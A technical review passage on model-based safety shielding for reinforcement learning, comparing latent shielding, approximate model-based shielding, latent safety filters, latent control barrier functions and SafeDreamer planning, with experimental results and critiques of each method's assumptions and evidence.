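The noise can also cause false alarms. In their talk slides, *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) argue that it inflates the estimated probability of a violation and makes the agent too cautious. Goodall and colleagues list a noise variance of 0.3, or a standard deviation of about 0.55, which is large for the driving task, where acceleration runs from −1 to 1.

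These false alarms become rarer as the policy becomes safer, because the imagined futures contain fewer reckless actions. He and colleagues train the policy to act more safely.

### The penalty for shielded actions

Training repeats three phases. The agent collects experience in the environment with the shield in place, the world model and classifier learn from that experience, and the policy learns from imagined futures 15 steps long. The shield does not intervene in the imagined futures.

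During data collection, a fixed negative reward replaces the environment's reward whenever a violation occurs or the shield overrides an action. The world model learns to predict this penalty like any other reward, and the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to it, so the shield should have to intervene less over time. Alshiekh and colleagues had already described such penalties for classical shielding, but their use with Dreamer agents was new.

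The penalty also passes the shield's mistakes on to the policy. If the shield blocks a harmless action, the agent receives a penalty for proposing it and may stop proposing it.

It is unclear which action the agent should record after an override. The pseudocode by He and colleagues stores the action that the policy proposed, together with the observation that followed the replacement. If their program does the same, the penalty applies to the right action, but the world model learns a false consequence for that action. Recording the replacement would give the world model correct data but apply the penalty to an action that the shield had chosen as safe.

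### Why the shield starts late

At the start of training, the shield relies on a world model and a classifier that have learned almost nothing, so it will miss hazards and raise false alarms. When the classifier misses a hazard, the agent runs into it, the environment reports a violation, and the classifier can learn from the new label. False alarms are harder to correct. If the classifier marks a harmless corridor as unsafe, the shield turns the agent back every time, so the agent never collects data from inside the corridor that could correct the classifier.

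Such a false alarm may last longer than those of a classifier that marks every state unsafe. With that classifier, every action fails the test, so the agent moves at random and still receives a true label at each step. But each step also counts as an override, so the penalty replaces every reward and the policy learns nothing about its task.

He and colleagues' remedy is to delay the shield's start, using what is called a shield introduction schedule. In the grid world, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, on in every second episode until episode 30, and always on after that. In the driving task, it came on after 60 episodes, 50 of which consisted of random actions. He and colleagues describe the rule as waiting for the violation loss to level off, but these settings are fixed numbers of episodes.

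In slides for a 2022 talk, He and colleagues suggest another schedule, in which the probability of switching the shield off declines gradually, and list the choice of the best schedule as an open question. The published comparison covers one schedule on the fixed grid, and agents with the schedule earned more reward than agents without it. Goodall and Belardinelli describe both the schedule and the penalty as tricky to tune, and their own method uses neither.

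### The experiments

He et al. tested the method in two small environments. In the grid world, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and can move in four directions or stand still. It earns 100 points for reaching a target and loses 40 for entering a red square, 10 for standing still and 1 for any other step. An episode lasts 500 steps. One version always uses the same grid, and another generates new grids. The shield's horizon was 2.

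In the driving task, a car starts 10 units from a cliff and has 20 steps to get as close to the edge as it can without going over. The agent receives the car's distance and speed as numbers and sets its acceleration. At each step, with a fixed probability of 0.1 or 0.5, the controls stick and the car repeats the previous action. The reward rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the edge, and is −5 if the car has fallen. The horizon is 6 steps.

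He and colleagues compared latent shielding with an unshielded Dreamer agent and with a Dreamer agent protected by bounded prescience shielding, which had access to the real simulator. The fourth agent used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which has no world model and trains a policy for reward while limiting its expected cost. CPO trained for twice as long as the others in the grid world and five times as long in the driving task. The results average five agents of each kind, trained from different random seeds. Reward and test violations are per episode, and training violations are totals.

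| Task | Measure | Latent shielding | No shield | Bounded prescience | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Test reward | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 | −2,925 |
| | Test violations | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| | Training violations | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| Generated grids | Test reward | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 | −1,588 |
| | Test violations | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
| | Training violations | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |
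| Cliff, sticking 0.1 | Test reward | 8.57 | 10.76 | 10.50 | 7.56 |
| | Test violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| | Training violations | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 | 973 |
| Cliff, sticking 0.5 | Test reward | 8.10 | 6.63 | 7.10 | 6.44 |
| | Test violations | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| | Training violations | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 | 3,126 |

The clearest result is in the grid world, where latent shielding reduced test violations more than seven-fold compared with the unshielded agent, on both the fixed grid and the generated ones. On generated grids, the shielded agent still entered a red square about once every 110 steps.

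The grid world is deterministic, and an agent next to a red square can always stand still, so a shield with a correct world model and classifier would need to look only one step ahead to prevent every violation. Bounded prescience shielding did prevent them all. The latent shield's remaining violations must therefore come mostly from wrong predictions or wrong labels, with perhaps some from random actions after a failed search. Because looking one step ahead is enough, the grid world doesn't test whether the shield can foresee a distant hazard.

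The results for training are weaker. On the fixed grid, violations during training fell by 45%. On generated grids they fell by 8%, from 15,309 to 14,018, which is less than the standard deviation of either group (4,686 without a shield and 1,852 with one). With five agents in each group, this difference could easily be chance. The drop may also be smaller because the world model takes longer to learn when the red squares keep changing place, so most violations happen before the shield becomes reliable.

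The agent with latent shielding also earned more reward than the other agents in both versions of the grid world, but for different reasons. On generated grids, it committed about 29 fewer violations per episode than the unshielded agent. A violation loses 40 points instead of 1, so avoiding them accounts for about 1,140 of the 1,259 points by which it beat that agent. On the fixed grid, avoiding violations accounts for fewer than 80 of the 1,919 extra points. The shielded agent must also have reached targets more efficiently or stood still less often there, perhaps because the violation labels improved its world model.

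The bounded prescience agent had no violations on generated grids but scored only 1,938 points. It had never entered a red square, and He and colleagues note in their slides that even this kind of shield can hinder exploration. A perfect shield during training may therefore leave the agent with a poorer world model and a less capable policy.

In the driving task with a sticking probability of 0.1, the shield brought no benefit at test time. None of the three Dreamer agents drove off the cliff, but the latent shielding agent earned about 20% less reward than the unshielded one (8.57 against 10.76). The standard deviations are around 3, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The loss is consistent with a shield that overestimates danger and stops the car too early, but no experiment isolated the cause. During training, the shield did reduce violations from 90 to 58.

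When the controls stuck half the time, latent shielding had the highest reward and the fewest test violations. He et al. suggest that its world model captured the randomness better than bounded prescience shielding did. But the difference in test violations was small relative to the spread. Latent shielding averaged 0.18 violations (standard deviation 0.84) and bounded prescience shielding averaged 0.22 (standard deviation 1.18). Bounded prescience shielding also had fewer violations during training, and its agent was restricted to four values of acceleration, while the latent shielding agent could use the full range.

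CPO did badly almost everywhere, but the unshielded Dreamer agent also beat it on most measures, so much of the gap between CPO and the shielded agent probably comes from the world model rather than the shielding. The unshielded agent is a more useful comparison, but He and colleagues didn't test the overrides, the penalty and the violation loss individually, so the effect of the overrides can't be separated from that of the other two.

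Later papers describe the method as looking further ahead than it did in these experiments. Goodall and Belardinelli give its horizon as 15 steps, compared with 5 for bounded prescience shielding. But 15 is the length of the imagined futures used to train the policy, while the shield itself looked 2 or 6 steps ahead.

### Lost guarantees and a possible gain in explanation

He and colleagues give up the formal guarantee of classical shielding. Their shield approximates H-bounded safety within the learned world model, and its safety in the real environment depends on how accurately the model captures the dynamics. They leave open whether anyone can build a version with formal guarantees or compensate for their absence. Slides for a later talk on their method include the unanswered question of how approximate the shield is.

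They also give up violation-free training. The price was between 58 violations in the easier driving task and 14,018 on the generated grids.

He and colleagues claim that latent shielding may be easier to explain than methods without a world model. A safety critic, for example, outputs only an estimate of future cost. When a latent shield overrides an action, an engineer can use the world model's decoder to turn the imagined futures into images and see the predicted violation. In the grid world, the images might show the agent moving onto a red square.

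Such images could help engineers find the source of a false alarm. If they show a red square where the real grid has none, the world model is probably wrong. If they show the agent on a harmless square, the error is more likely in the classifier. But the classifier uses the latent state, not the decoded image, so the image may omit or misrepresent whatever triggered the label. He and colleagues decoded predictions to compare the agents' world models, but they didn't test whether decoded futures help people understand an override.

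## Predicting violations beyond the horizon

A car is 9 units from the edge of a cliff and moving toward it at 5 units per step. Braking reduces its speed by 1 unit before each move, so even if the driver brakes at every step, the car moves 4, 3, 2 and then 1 unit. It reaches the edge after three steps and goes over on the fourth. A shield with a horizon of three steps finds no violation and classifies the car as safe, even though it is already in a doomed state.

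The driver's mistake came one step earlier, 14 units from the edge. Stopping from a speed of 5 takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units, so braking then would have left 4. Instead, the driver held that speed for one more step, which left 9 units, too few to stop. The three-step check allows this mistake too, because the car can hold its speed once, brake twice and still be 2 units from the edge.

A longer horizon would help, but the length needed depends on the situation. To catch the mistake, the check must cover five steps at a speed of 5 and 20 steps at a speed of 20. A learned world model uses each predicted latent state as the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. Goodall and Belardinelli consider long imagined futures impractical for this reason.

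The alternative is to imagine only a few steps and use a learned number to summarize what happens after them. This can be a safety critic's estimate of the total penalty for future violations if the agent keeps following its current policy. It can also be a safety value, which is negative if the agent can't avoid a violation even by acting as safely as possible.

### Adding a safety critic

Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) uses a safety critic. For a latent state $x$, the critic estimates

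$$V^C(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} c_t\right],$$

where $c_t$ is the cost $t$ steps later, 10 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the agent follows its task policy, the one it trains for reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997, so later costs count slightly less.

The critic can cover many steps because it learns each state's estimate from the estimate for the next state. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot in a grid world where a conveyor belt ends in a vat of acid. A robot that looks only two squares ahead can step onto the belt without detecting the danger. The critic first learns that the last square of the belt leads to a high cost, then that the square before it does too, and so on back to the start of the belt. The robot can then avoid stepping on.

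To check an action, AMBS imagines futures of $H = 15$ steps that begin with the action and continue with the task policy. The cost of one imagined future is

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t + \min\{v_1(\hat x_H),\ v_2(\hat x_H)\}.$$

The sum contains the costs the world model predicts over the imagined trajectory. The last term is the smaller of two critics' estimates for the final latent state. Goodall and Belardinelli use the smaller estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate costs, which would make the shield too cautious. But when only one critic correctly predicts a violation, the shield uses the other critic's wrong estimate.

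An imagined future counts as safe if its cost is below $\gamma^{T-1} \cdot 10$, where $T = 30$ is the extended horizon. The threshold is about 9.17, the discounted cost of a single violation at step 30. The discounted cost is higher for an earlier violation and lower for a later one.

This test is exact only if the predicted costs are. The cost is 9.17 for a violation at step 30 and 9.14 for one at step 31, and a learned critic's estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish the two. The printed formula also adds the critics' estimate without discounting it for the preceding steps, which would extend the horizon to about 45 steps instead of 30.

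A larger problem is that the critic outputs an average. Suppose the car's brakes fail half the time, but this only becomes clear after step 15. The critic's estimate is then about 5, well below 9.17, so the future counts as safe. If all the imagined futures end in such a state, the shield counts them all as safe even though the real risk is one half. The test therefore detects violations beyond step 15 only if they are almost certain.

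### The decision rule and the backup policy

AMBS imagines 512 futures for each proposed action and calculates the share that are safe. It allows the action if this share is at least

$$1 - \Delta + \varepsilon = 1 - 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the violation probability that the user will tolerate, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin for error in the estimate. At most 5 of the 512 futures may be unsafe.

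The margin makes the shield much stricter than $\Delta$ suggests. The user tolerates a 10% risk, but even if every imagined future were judged correctly, an action with a true risk of 3% would pass only about 0.2% of the time, and one with a risk of 1% would pass about 60% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli chose this stricter version, but they point out that one could subtract the margin instead. The required share would then be 0.81, so up to 97 futures could be unsafe, and the shield would raise fewer false alarms but miss more hazards.

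If the action fails the test, a backup policy takes over for that step. AMBS trains this second policy in the world model to minimise the expected discounted cost, ignoring reward. Latent shielding instead looked for another action or picked one at random. Engineers can also write the backup policy by hand where a good one is obvious, such as braking in a car. The shield doesn't check the backup policy's action, so its protection depends on how well that policy has learned to avoid violations. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training.

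### Results on Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained AMBS on five Atari games for 10 million steps each and counted every violation during training. They compared it with an unshielded Dreamer agent and with a Dreamer agent trained with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that penalises violations and adjusts the penalty's weight as training proceeds. They also compared it with IQN and Rainbow, which have no world model and do not account for safety.

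| Violations in training | Dreamer | AMBS | Dreamer with penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

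AMBS had fewer violations than the unshielded Dreamer agent in every game, with reductions ranging from 21% in *Enduro* to 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. Its best episode score was also much higher in some games, such as *Seaquest*, where it reached 145,550 points, compared with 4,860 without the shield. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that safety and reward are correlated in these games, which makes sense where a violation makes the agent lose a life and so the chance to score more points.

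Each of these numbers comes from a single run, because computing resources were limited. Training runs of the same agent can differ a lot, and the highest score in a run is especially affected by chance. The large reductions in *Double Dunk* and *Kung-Fu Master* are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the smaller ones could be.

AMBS had its weakest result on *Enduro*, a racing game in which the safety requirement is not to crash. IQN and Rainbow, which had no shield, both crashed less often than AMBS, and Rainbow also had a slightly higher best score. Goodall and Belardinelli can't explain this with confidence but suggest that the Dreamer agent may be less suited to the game. If so, a poorly suited agent with a shield can be less safe than a better agent without one.

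The experiments also don't measure how much the critics contribute. They don't include a version of AMBS without the critics, so the improvement could come from the longer horizon, the backup policy or the larger number of imagined futures.

### When the policy and the shield fight for control

In the Atari games, an agent can often score well without violating the safety requirement, but in other tasks safety and reward conflict. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies AMBS to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves towards a goal past unsafe areas. The agent receives a camera image and outputs two continuous numbers that control the robot's motion.

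Without changes, AMBS produced very uneven rewards. Goodall and Belardinelli hypothesize that the task policy and the shield work against each other. The task policy proposes the shortest route, which runs through an unsafe area, and the shield replaces each proposed action with braking. Neither policy steers the robot around the area, so the robot stays where it is.

The cliff example shows why the shield can intervene far from the danger. Suppose the car's task policy always keeps a speed of 5. From any distance under 150 units, the car will go over the edge within 30 steps. A perfect safety critic for this policy therefore makes the shield intervene up to 150 units from the edge, although the car needs only 10 units to stop. After one step of braking, the task policy proposes driving on, and the shield blocks this again.

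The remedy is to train the task policy to avoid violations as well. Goodall and Belardinelli tried three ways of doing this. The simplest, the penalty critic, subtracts a weighted estimate of future cost from the estimate of future reward:

$$G_t - \alpha\, G^C_t.$$

The other two methods, PLPG and COPT, keep this penalty and also give the policy less credit for reward it earns dangerously. PLPG scales the reward by how likely the agent is to stay safe after the chosen action, compared with the backup policy's usual chance of staying safe from the same state. COPT scales the reward towards zero in imagined futures that contain a violation.

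The table gives the average reward per episode and the total number of violations in training, over five runs with different random seeds. The comparison agent is again a Dreamer agent with a Lagrangian penalty and no shield.

| Task and training length | Measure | AMBS, penalty critic | AMBS, PLPG | AMBS, COPT | Dreamer with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1M frames | Reward | 17.32 | 17.76 | 18.19 | 19.15 |
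| | Violations | 9,354 | 13,937 | 10,766 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5M frames | Reward | 10.64 | 10.30 | 9.16 | 15.78 |
| | Violations | 29,720 | 30,673 | 30,839 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1, 1M frames | Reward | 8.87 | 5.86 | 5.96 | 11.23 |
| | Violations | 11,423 | 13,236 | 14,500 | 28,639 |
| PointGoal1, 10M frames | Reward | 16.60 | 19.45 | 18.66 | 19.74 |
| | Violations | 19,039 | 17,049 | 18,320 | 46,153 |

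All three versions cut violations by roughly half or more, and the differences are large compared with the 95% confidence intervals. They also earned less reward, especially in PointGoal2, where none of the agents seemed to have finished learning. In the 10-million-frame runs, the agent with the simple penalty critic became unstable. PLPG earned nearly as much reward as the unshielded agent, with little more than a third as many violations.

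PLPG's totals also suggest that most violations happen early. It had 13,937 violations after one million frames and 17,049 after ten million, so if the runs are comparable, about four fifths occurred in the first tenth of training. This fits a shield that has to learn from violations before it can prevent them.

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield depends partly on the task policy, although they describe shielding as independent of it because safety is supposed to rest on the shield alone. The critics estimate costs for one particular task policy, so they need retraining whenever that policy changes. In Safety Gym, the shield worked well only after Goodall and Belardinelli had trained the policy to cooperate with it. Their published summary lists a closer study of the method's key components as future work.

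### The safety value

Control theorists have a different way of finding doomed states, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts with a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in a violation. The safety value is the solution of

$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state after action $a$. The value is the smallest margin the agent will have from now on if it always acts to keep that smallest margin as large as possible.

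The car's margin is its distance to the edge. From 9 units away at a speed of 5, full braking gives margins of 9, 5, 2, 0 and −1, so the safety value is −1. From 14 units away, the margins are 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4, so the value is 4. Both cars are still on the road, but the value is already negative for the one that can't stop before the edge.

Engineers normally solve this equation on a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. In one experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the world model's latent state has 544 numbers, too many for a grid. Their latent safety filter instead approximates the solution by reinforcement learning inside the world model. It uses the safety classifier's learned margin in place of a handwritten one and trains on predicted latent states rather than real ones.

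This kind of learning needs a small change to the equation, because the original has more than one solution. If the margin never falls below −100, for example, a value of −100 for every state also satisfies it, although this says nothing about safety. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted form,

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(x')\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

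where $x'$ is the next latent state and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This equation has a single solution, and repeated updates approach it. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original safety value.

A smaller $\gamma$ gives more weight to the current margin and less to the distant future. For the doomed car at 9 units, the discounted value is −0.80 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but +0.86 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the filter would therefore classify the car as safe.

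The effect is easy to calculate for a classifier that outputs 1 for every safe state and −1 after a permanent failure. If a failure is unavoidable and the agent can delay it by at most $k$ steps, the discounted value is

$$1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative up to 68 steps before the failure, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ only up to 6. Discounting therefore brings back a kind of horizon, though it can be much longer than how far ahead a shield could reliably predict.

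The equation also averages over the possible next states when the world model is random. If an action has a 10% chance of leading to a value of −1 and a 90% chance of leading to 1, the average is 0.8, so the action looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention that using the worst of several sampled next states could make the filter more cautious.

### How the filter learns and acts

Training uses imagined futures, so the agent doesn't have to commit any further violations in the real environment. Training produces the value and a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value and serves as the backup policy. In the experiment with a simulated car, each imagined future starts from a recorded observation that the encoder has turned into a latent state. After 25 steps, training restarts from another observation so that the predictions don't drift too far from the data. The learned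 value can still reflect events more than 25 steps away, because each state's value depends on the next state's value, as with the safety critic.

When the agent acts, the filter predicts only one step ahead:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} \text{the proposed action} & \text{if } V(\hat x_{t+1}) > \varepsilon \\ \text{the safety policy's action} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In theory the threshold $\varepsilon$ could be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on a real robot to leave room for errors and delays. The filter's look-ahead computation happens almost entirely during training, so the filter needs only one predicted latent state per action, while AMBS needs 7,680 (512 futures of 15 steps each).

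### Testing the value against an exact answer

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem whose correct answer they could calculate. A simulated car must avoid a round obstacle while moving at a constant 1 metre a second. It can turn left, turn right or go straight, but it cannot brake, so it cannot avoid a collision if it is just in front of the obstacle and pointing at it. The world model learned from images and the car's heading in 2,000 recordings of random driving.

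They compared the latent filter with one trained the same way on the car's exact position and heading, using the true dynamics and margin. Both filters classified a large set of states as safe or unsafe, with a grid solution as the reference.

| Share of all states | Latent filter | Filter with true state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Unsafe, judged safe (missed hazard) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
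| Safe, judged unsafe (false alarm) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe, judged unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The F1 score combines the share of states judged safe that are actually safe with the share of safe states that the filter recognises. The two filters have almost equal scores but make different errors. The latent filter missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states, while the filter with the true state missed 5%. However, the latent filter raised more than twice as many false alarms.

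A correct verdict is useful only if the safety policy can avoid the obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues started the car in 250 states from which an exact controller can always keep it safe. The latent filter's safety policy kept the car safe from 240 of them, and the policy of the filter given the true state did so from 246. The test was favourable because the world model's training data covered the whole area and every action. A filter whose world model had never learned about right turns gave wrong verdicts.

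### Preventing blocks from falling and sweets from spilling

In the block task, the classifier marked the recorded failure only at step 28, once the red blocks lay flat. The safety value turned negative at step 14, as soon as the blocks began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues then ran the task from 50 starting positions. The base policy was a Dreamer agent whose reward already included a penalty for toppling a block. They also tested SQRL, an existing method whose safety critic estimates the risk of a future violation. For a fair comparison, they gave it the same world model and classifier as the latent filter.

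| Method | Success without a violation | Violation | Task not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with violations from 18 to 10, which is encouraging but not conclusive with only 50 runs. The difference between the latent filter and SQRL at its lower threshold is clearer. SQRL had violations in 11 runs, almost the same number, but it completed the task safely in only 4, compared with 40 for the latent filter. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that SQRL is extremely sensitive to its threshold. Their table includes only one threshold for the latent filter, so we can't tell from it how sensitive that method is.

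In the Skittles task, a human operator first controlled the real robot. When the operator held the bag by its closed end and tried to pull it up sharply, the filter blocked the movement. It slowed side-to-side movements with the same grip but did not block them. When the operator held the bag by its open end, the filter allowed the lift.

Nakamura and colleagues then applied the same filter to two policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. To make the first one reliably dangerous, they demonstrated lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet and the fourth involved 24% of the bag, while the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85%. The second policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one sweet in its runs with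 or without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a dangerous movement with bags the filter had not been trained on. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with a black cloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

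### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The latent filter does nothing until the agent is close to a doomed state, then gives the safety policy full control. This can prevent a spill, but it can also stop the robot from finishing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that changes the agent's intended action only as much as necessary to keep it safe.

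Their method uses a control barrier function, a function $B$ that is positive in safe states and for which some action always satisfies

$$B(\text{next state}) \geq \alpha\, B(\text{current state}), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha < 1.$$

The condition limits how quickly the agent can use up its safety margin. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a current value of 10, the next value must be at least 9, and the one after that at least 8.1. The value can approach zero but can't fall below it. A driver under this condition has to slow down gradually, instead of driving at full speed until the filter brakes hard. With $\alpha = 0$, the condition only requires the next state not to be doomed.

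In theory, the safety value can serve as $B$. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the learned safety value of taking action $a$ in latent state $x$ and doing the best possible afterwards. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$Q(x,a) - \varepsilon \geq \alpha\bigl(Q(x, a_{\text{safe}}) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action. In practice, it samples thousands of candidate actions, discards those that fail the condition and takes the closest of the rest. If none remains, the safety policy takes over.

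Nakamura and colleagues found two reasons why the earlier filter's value doesn't work well here. One is that the classifier can output almost 1 for every safe state, so a state with a metre to spare and one with a centimetre to spare have nearly the same value. These values don't show which of two actions is safer until failure is very close. Penalizing the classifier's slope makes its output change more gradually and needs no extra labels.

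They support this with a theorem. If $L_\ell$ is the greatest steepness of the margin and $L_f$ limits how much the dynamics can spread two nearby states apart, the greatest steepness of the discounted value is at most

$$L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma L_f < 1.$$

The theorem shows that a smooth margin guarantees a smooth value if $L_f$ is small enough. This condition is demanding. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_f$ must be below about 1.01, so nearby states may hardly move apart in a single step. Nakamura and colleagues read the theorem as showing that a smooth value requires a smooth margin, but it doesn't rule out a smooth value with a steep margin. The experiments are better evidence for this requirement than the theorem is.

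The other problem is the training data. The earlier filter was trained mostly on futures in which the safety policy was acting, and a cautious safety policy may never grasp the bag. The filter then has to evaluate task-related actions that were rare in its training. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half of the training futures from a task policy.

They tested the smoother filter on a simulated car with two obstacles. The unfiltered policy avoided both in 41 of 100 runs. With the slope penalty, the switching filter and the smoother filter both avoided them in all 100, but the smoother filter changed the steering command by 45% less on average (1.1 instead of 2.0). The gap is this large partly because the slope penalty made the switching filter's corrections larger. Without the penalty, the switching filter's corrections averaged 1.5 and 97 runs were safe, so the smoother filter's corrections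 were about 27% smaller than the original design's.

The real robot's task policy was trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations of lifting the bag of Skittles. Each method had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Spill | Safe, but bag not lifted | Safe lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function without slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
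| Barrier function with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot completed the task no more often than it did without a filter. The new filter guided the robot to a safe grip and more than doubled the rate of safe lifts. The improvement came from the slope penalty, since the same method without it did no better than switching.

The results depended strongly on the starting arrangement. In the one that always led to unsafe actions, safe lifts rose from 0% to 100%. In the one where the policy could choose between several grips, they rose only from 15% to 40%, and the robot failed to lift the bag in the remaining 60% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes pushed the robot into positions that weren't in the task policy's training data, so the policy couldn't continue the task.

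In another test, the robot replayed a fixed unsafe lift. The new filter removed the upward part of the motion and let the bag slide along the table. When Nakamura and colleagues left the task policy's futures out of training, the filter produced erratic movements, and the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

The filter also has to be fast. Running the world model separately for each candidate took 41 milliseconds for 10 actions and ran out of memory at 50. Using $Q$ directly, the filter could check 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds.

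### Expected cost and best effort

The safety critic in AMBS is based on the agent continuing to follow its policy, while the safety value in a latent filter is based on the agent doing its best to stay safe. For the car whose policy always keeps a speed of 5, a perfect critic with a 30-step horizon leads the shield to intervene once the edge is less than 150 units away, because the policy will drive over it within that horizon. A perfect safety value leads the filter to intervene at less than 15 units, because one more step at full speed would leave less than the 10 units the car needs to stop.

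Every intervention between 15 and 150 units is a false alarm in the sense that the agent could still avoid the violation. As with latent shielding, these false alarms disappear if the task policy learns to brake in time, which may be one reason training the policy for safety helped AMBS in Safety Gym. The safety value doesn't have this problem because it assumes the safety policy will take over when necessary.

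The earlier warning can still be useful. A filter that waits until 15 units relies on a safety policy that brakes immediately and fully. If the learned policy brakes too gently, the car goes over, even though the verdict was correct for a perfect driver. In the test with the round obstacle, the latent filter's safety policy failed from 10 starting states that an exact controller could have handled. A shield that intervenes at 150 units gives a mediocre backup policy far more room. Raising the latent filter's threshold $\varepsilon$ also gives the safety policy more room, without making the verdict depend on a reckless task policy.

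Estimation errors also affect safety values and safety critics differently. The safety value takes a maximum over actions, so random errors tend to make it pick an action whose value is overestimated. The filter is then too optimistic and can miss hazards. A safety critic's estimate can be too high or too low, but AMBS uses the smaller of two estimates, which makes missed hazards more likely.

The safety value is easier to reuse because its filter needs only the proposed action. The same filter protected a human operator and two different robot policies. AMBS has to run the task policy inside the world model, which is impossible when a person is in control. The barrier-function method is less independent of the task policy, since half of its training futures come from a particular one.

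None of these experiments compares AMBS with a latent safety filter on the same task. The comparison with SQRL on the block task comes closest, but SQRL's critic assumes that the agent will follow a policy trained to minimise risk, not the task policy. The experiment therefore compares two measures of how well the agent can avoid violations when it tries to, expected risk and smallest margin. It doesn't test how many false alarms come from assuming that the agent will continue its task.

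## Using predicted violations to choose plans and train policies

A shield uses predicted violations to check the actions that the agent's policy proposes, one at a time. A planner can simulate hundreds of action sequences, compare their predicted violations and rewards, and carry out the best one. Predicted violations can also be used to train the policy to propose fewer dangerous actions.

Errors in the model affect planning and training differently from a shield. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe, a shield lets it through only if the policy happens to propose it. Planning and training both search for actions with favourable predictions, and the prediction for such an action can be very favourable.

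### Ranking imagined plans

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built *SafeDreamer*, a Dreamer agent that can use predicted violations both to choose plans and to train its policy. Its world model has a cost head that predicts the cost of each step, which is usually 1 if the step contains a violation. Two critics estimate the reward and the cost that follow an imagined future.

The simplest version plans before every action, using a search procedure called the constrained cross-entropy method:

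1. For each of the next 15 steps, the planner stores a mean and a standard deviation for the action. It draws 500 action sequences from these normal distributions.
2. The world model predicts the latent states for each sequence, along with their rewards and costs.
3. The planner scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode, $\frac{L}{H}\sum_t \gamma^t \hat c_t$, where $H$ is 15 and $L$ is the episode length. A sequence counts as safe if the result is below a limit $b = 2$.
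4. If too few sequences are safe, the planner ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first. Otherwise it drops the unsafe ones and ranks the rest by predicted reward.
5. It computes a new mean and standard deviation from the top-ranked sequences and draws again.

After six rounds, the planner draws one sequence from the final distribution, and the agent carries out the first action in that sequence. The planner predicts 45,000 latent states per action, compared with 7,680 for approximate model-based shielding.

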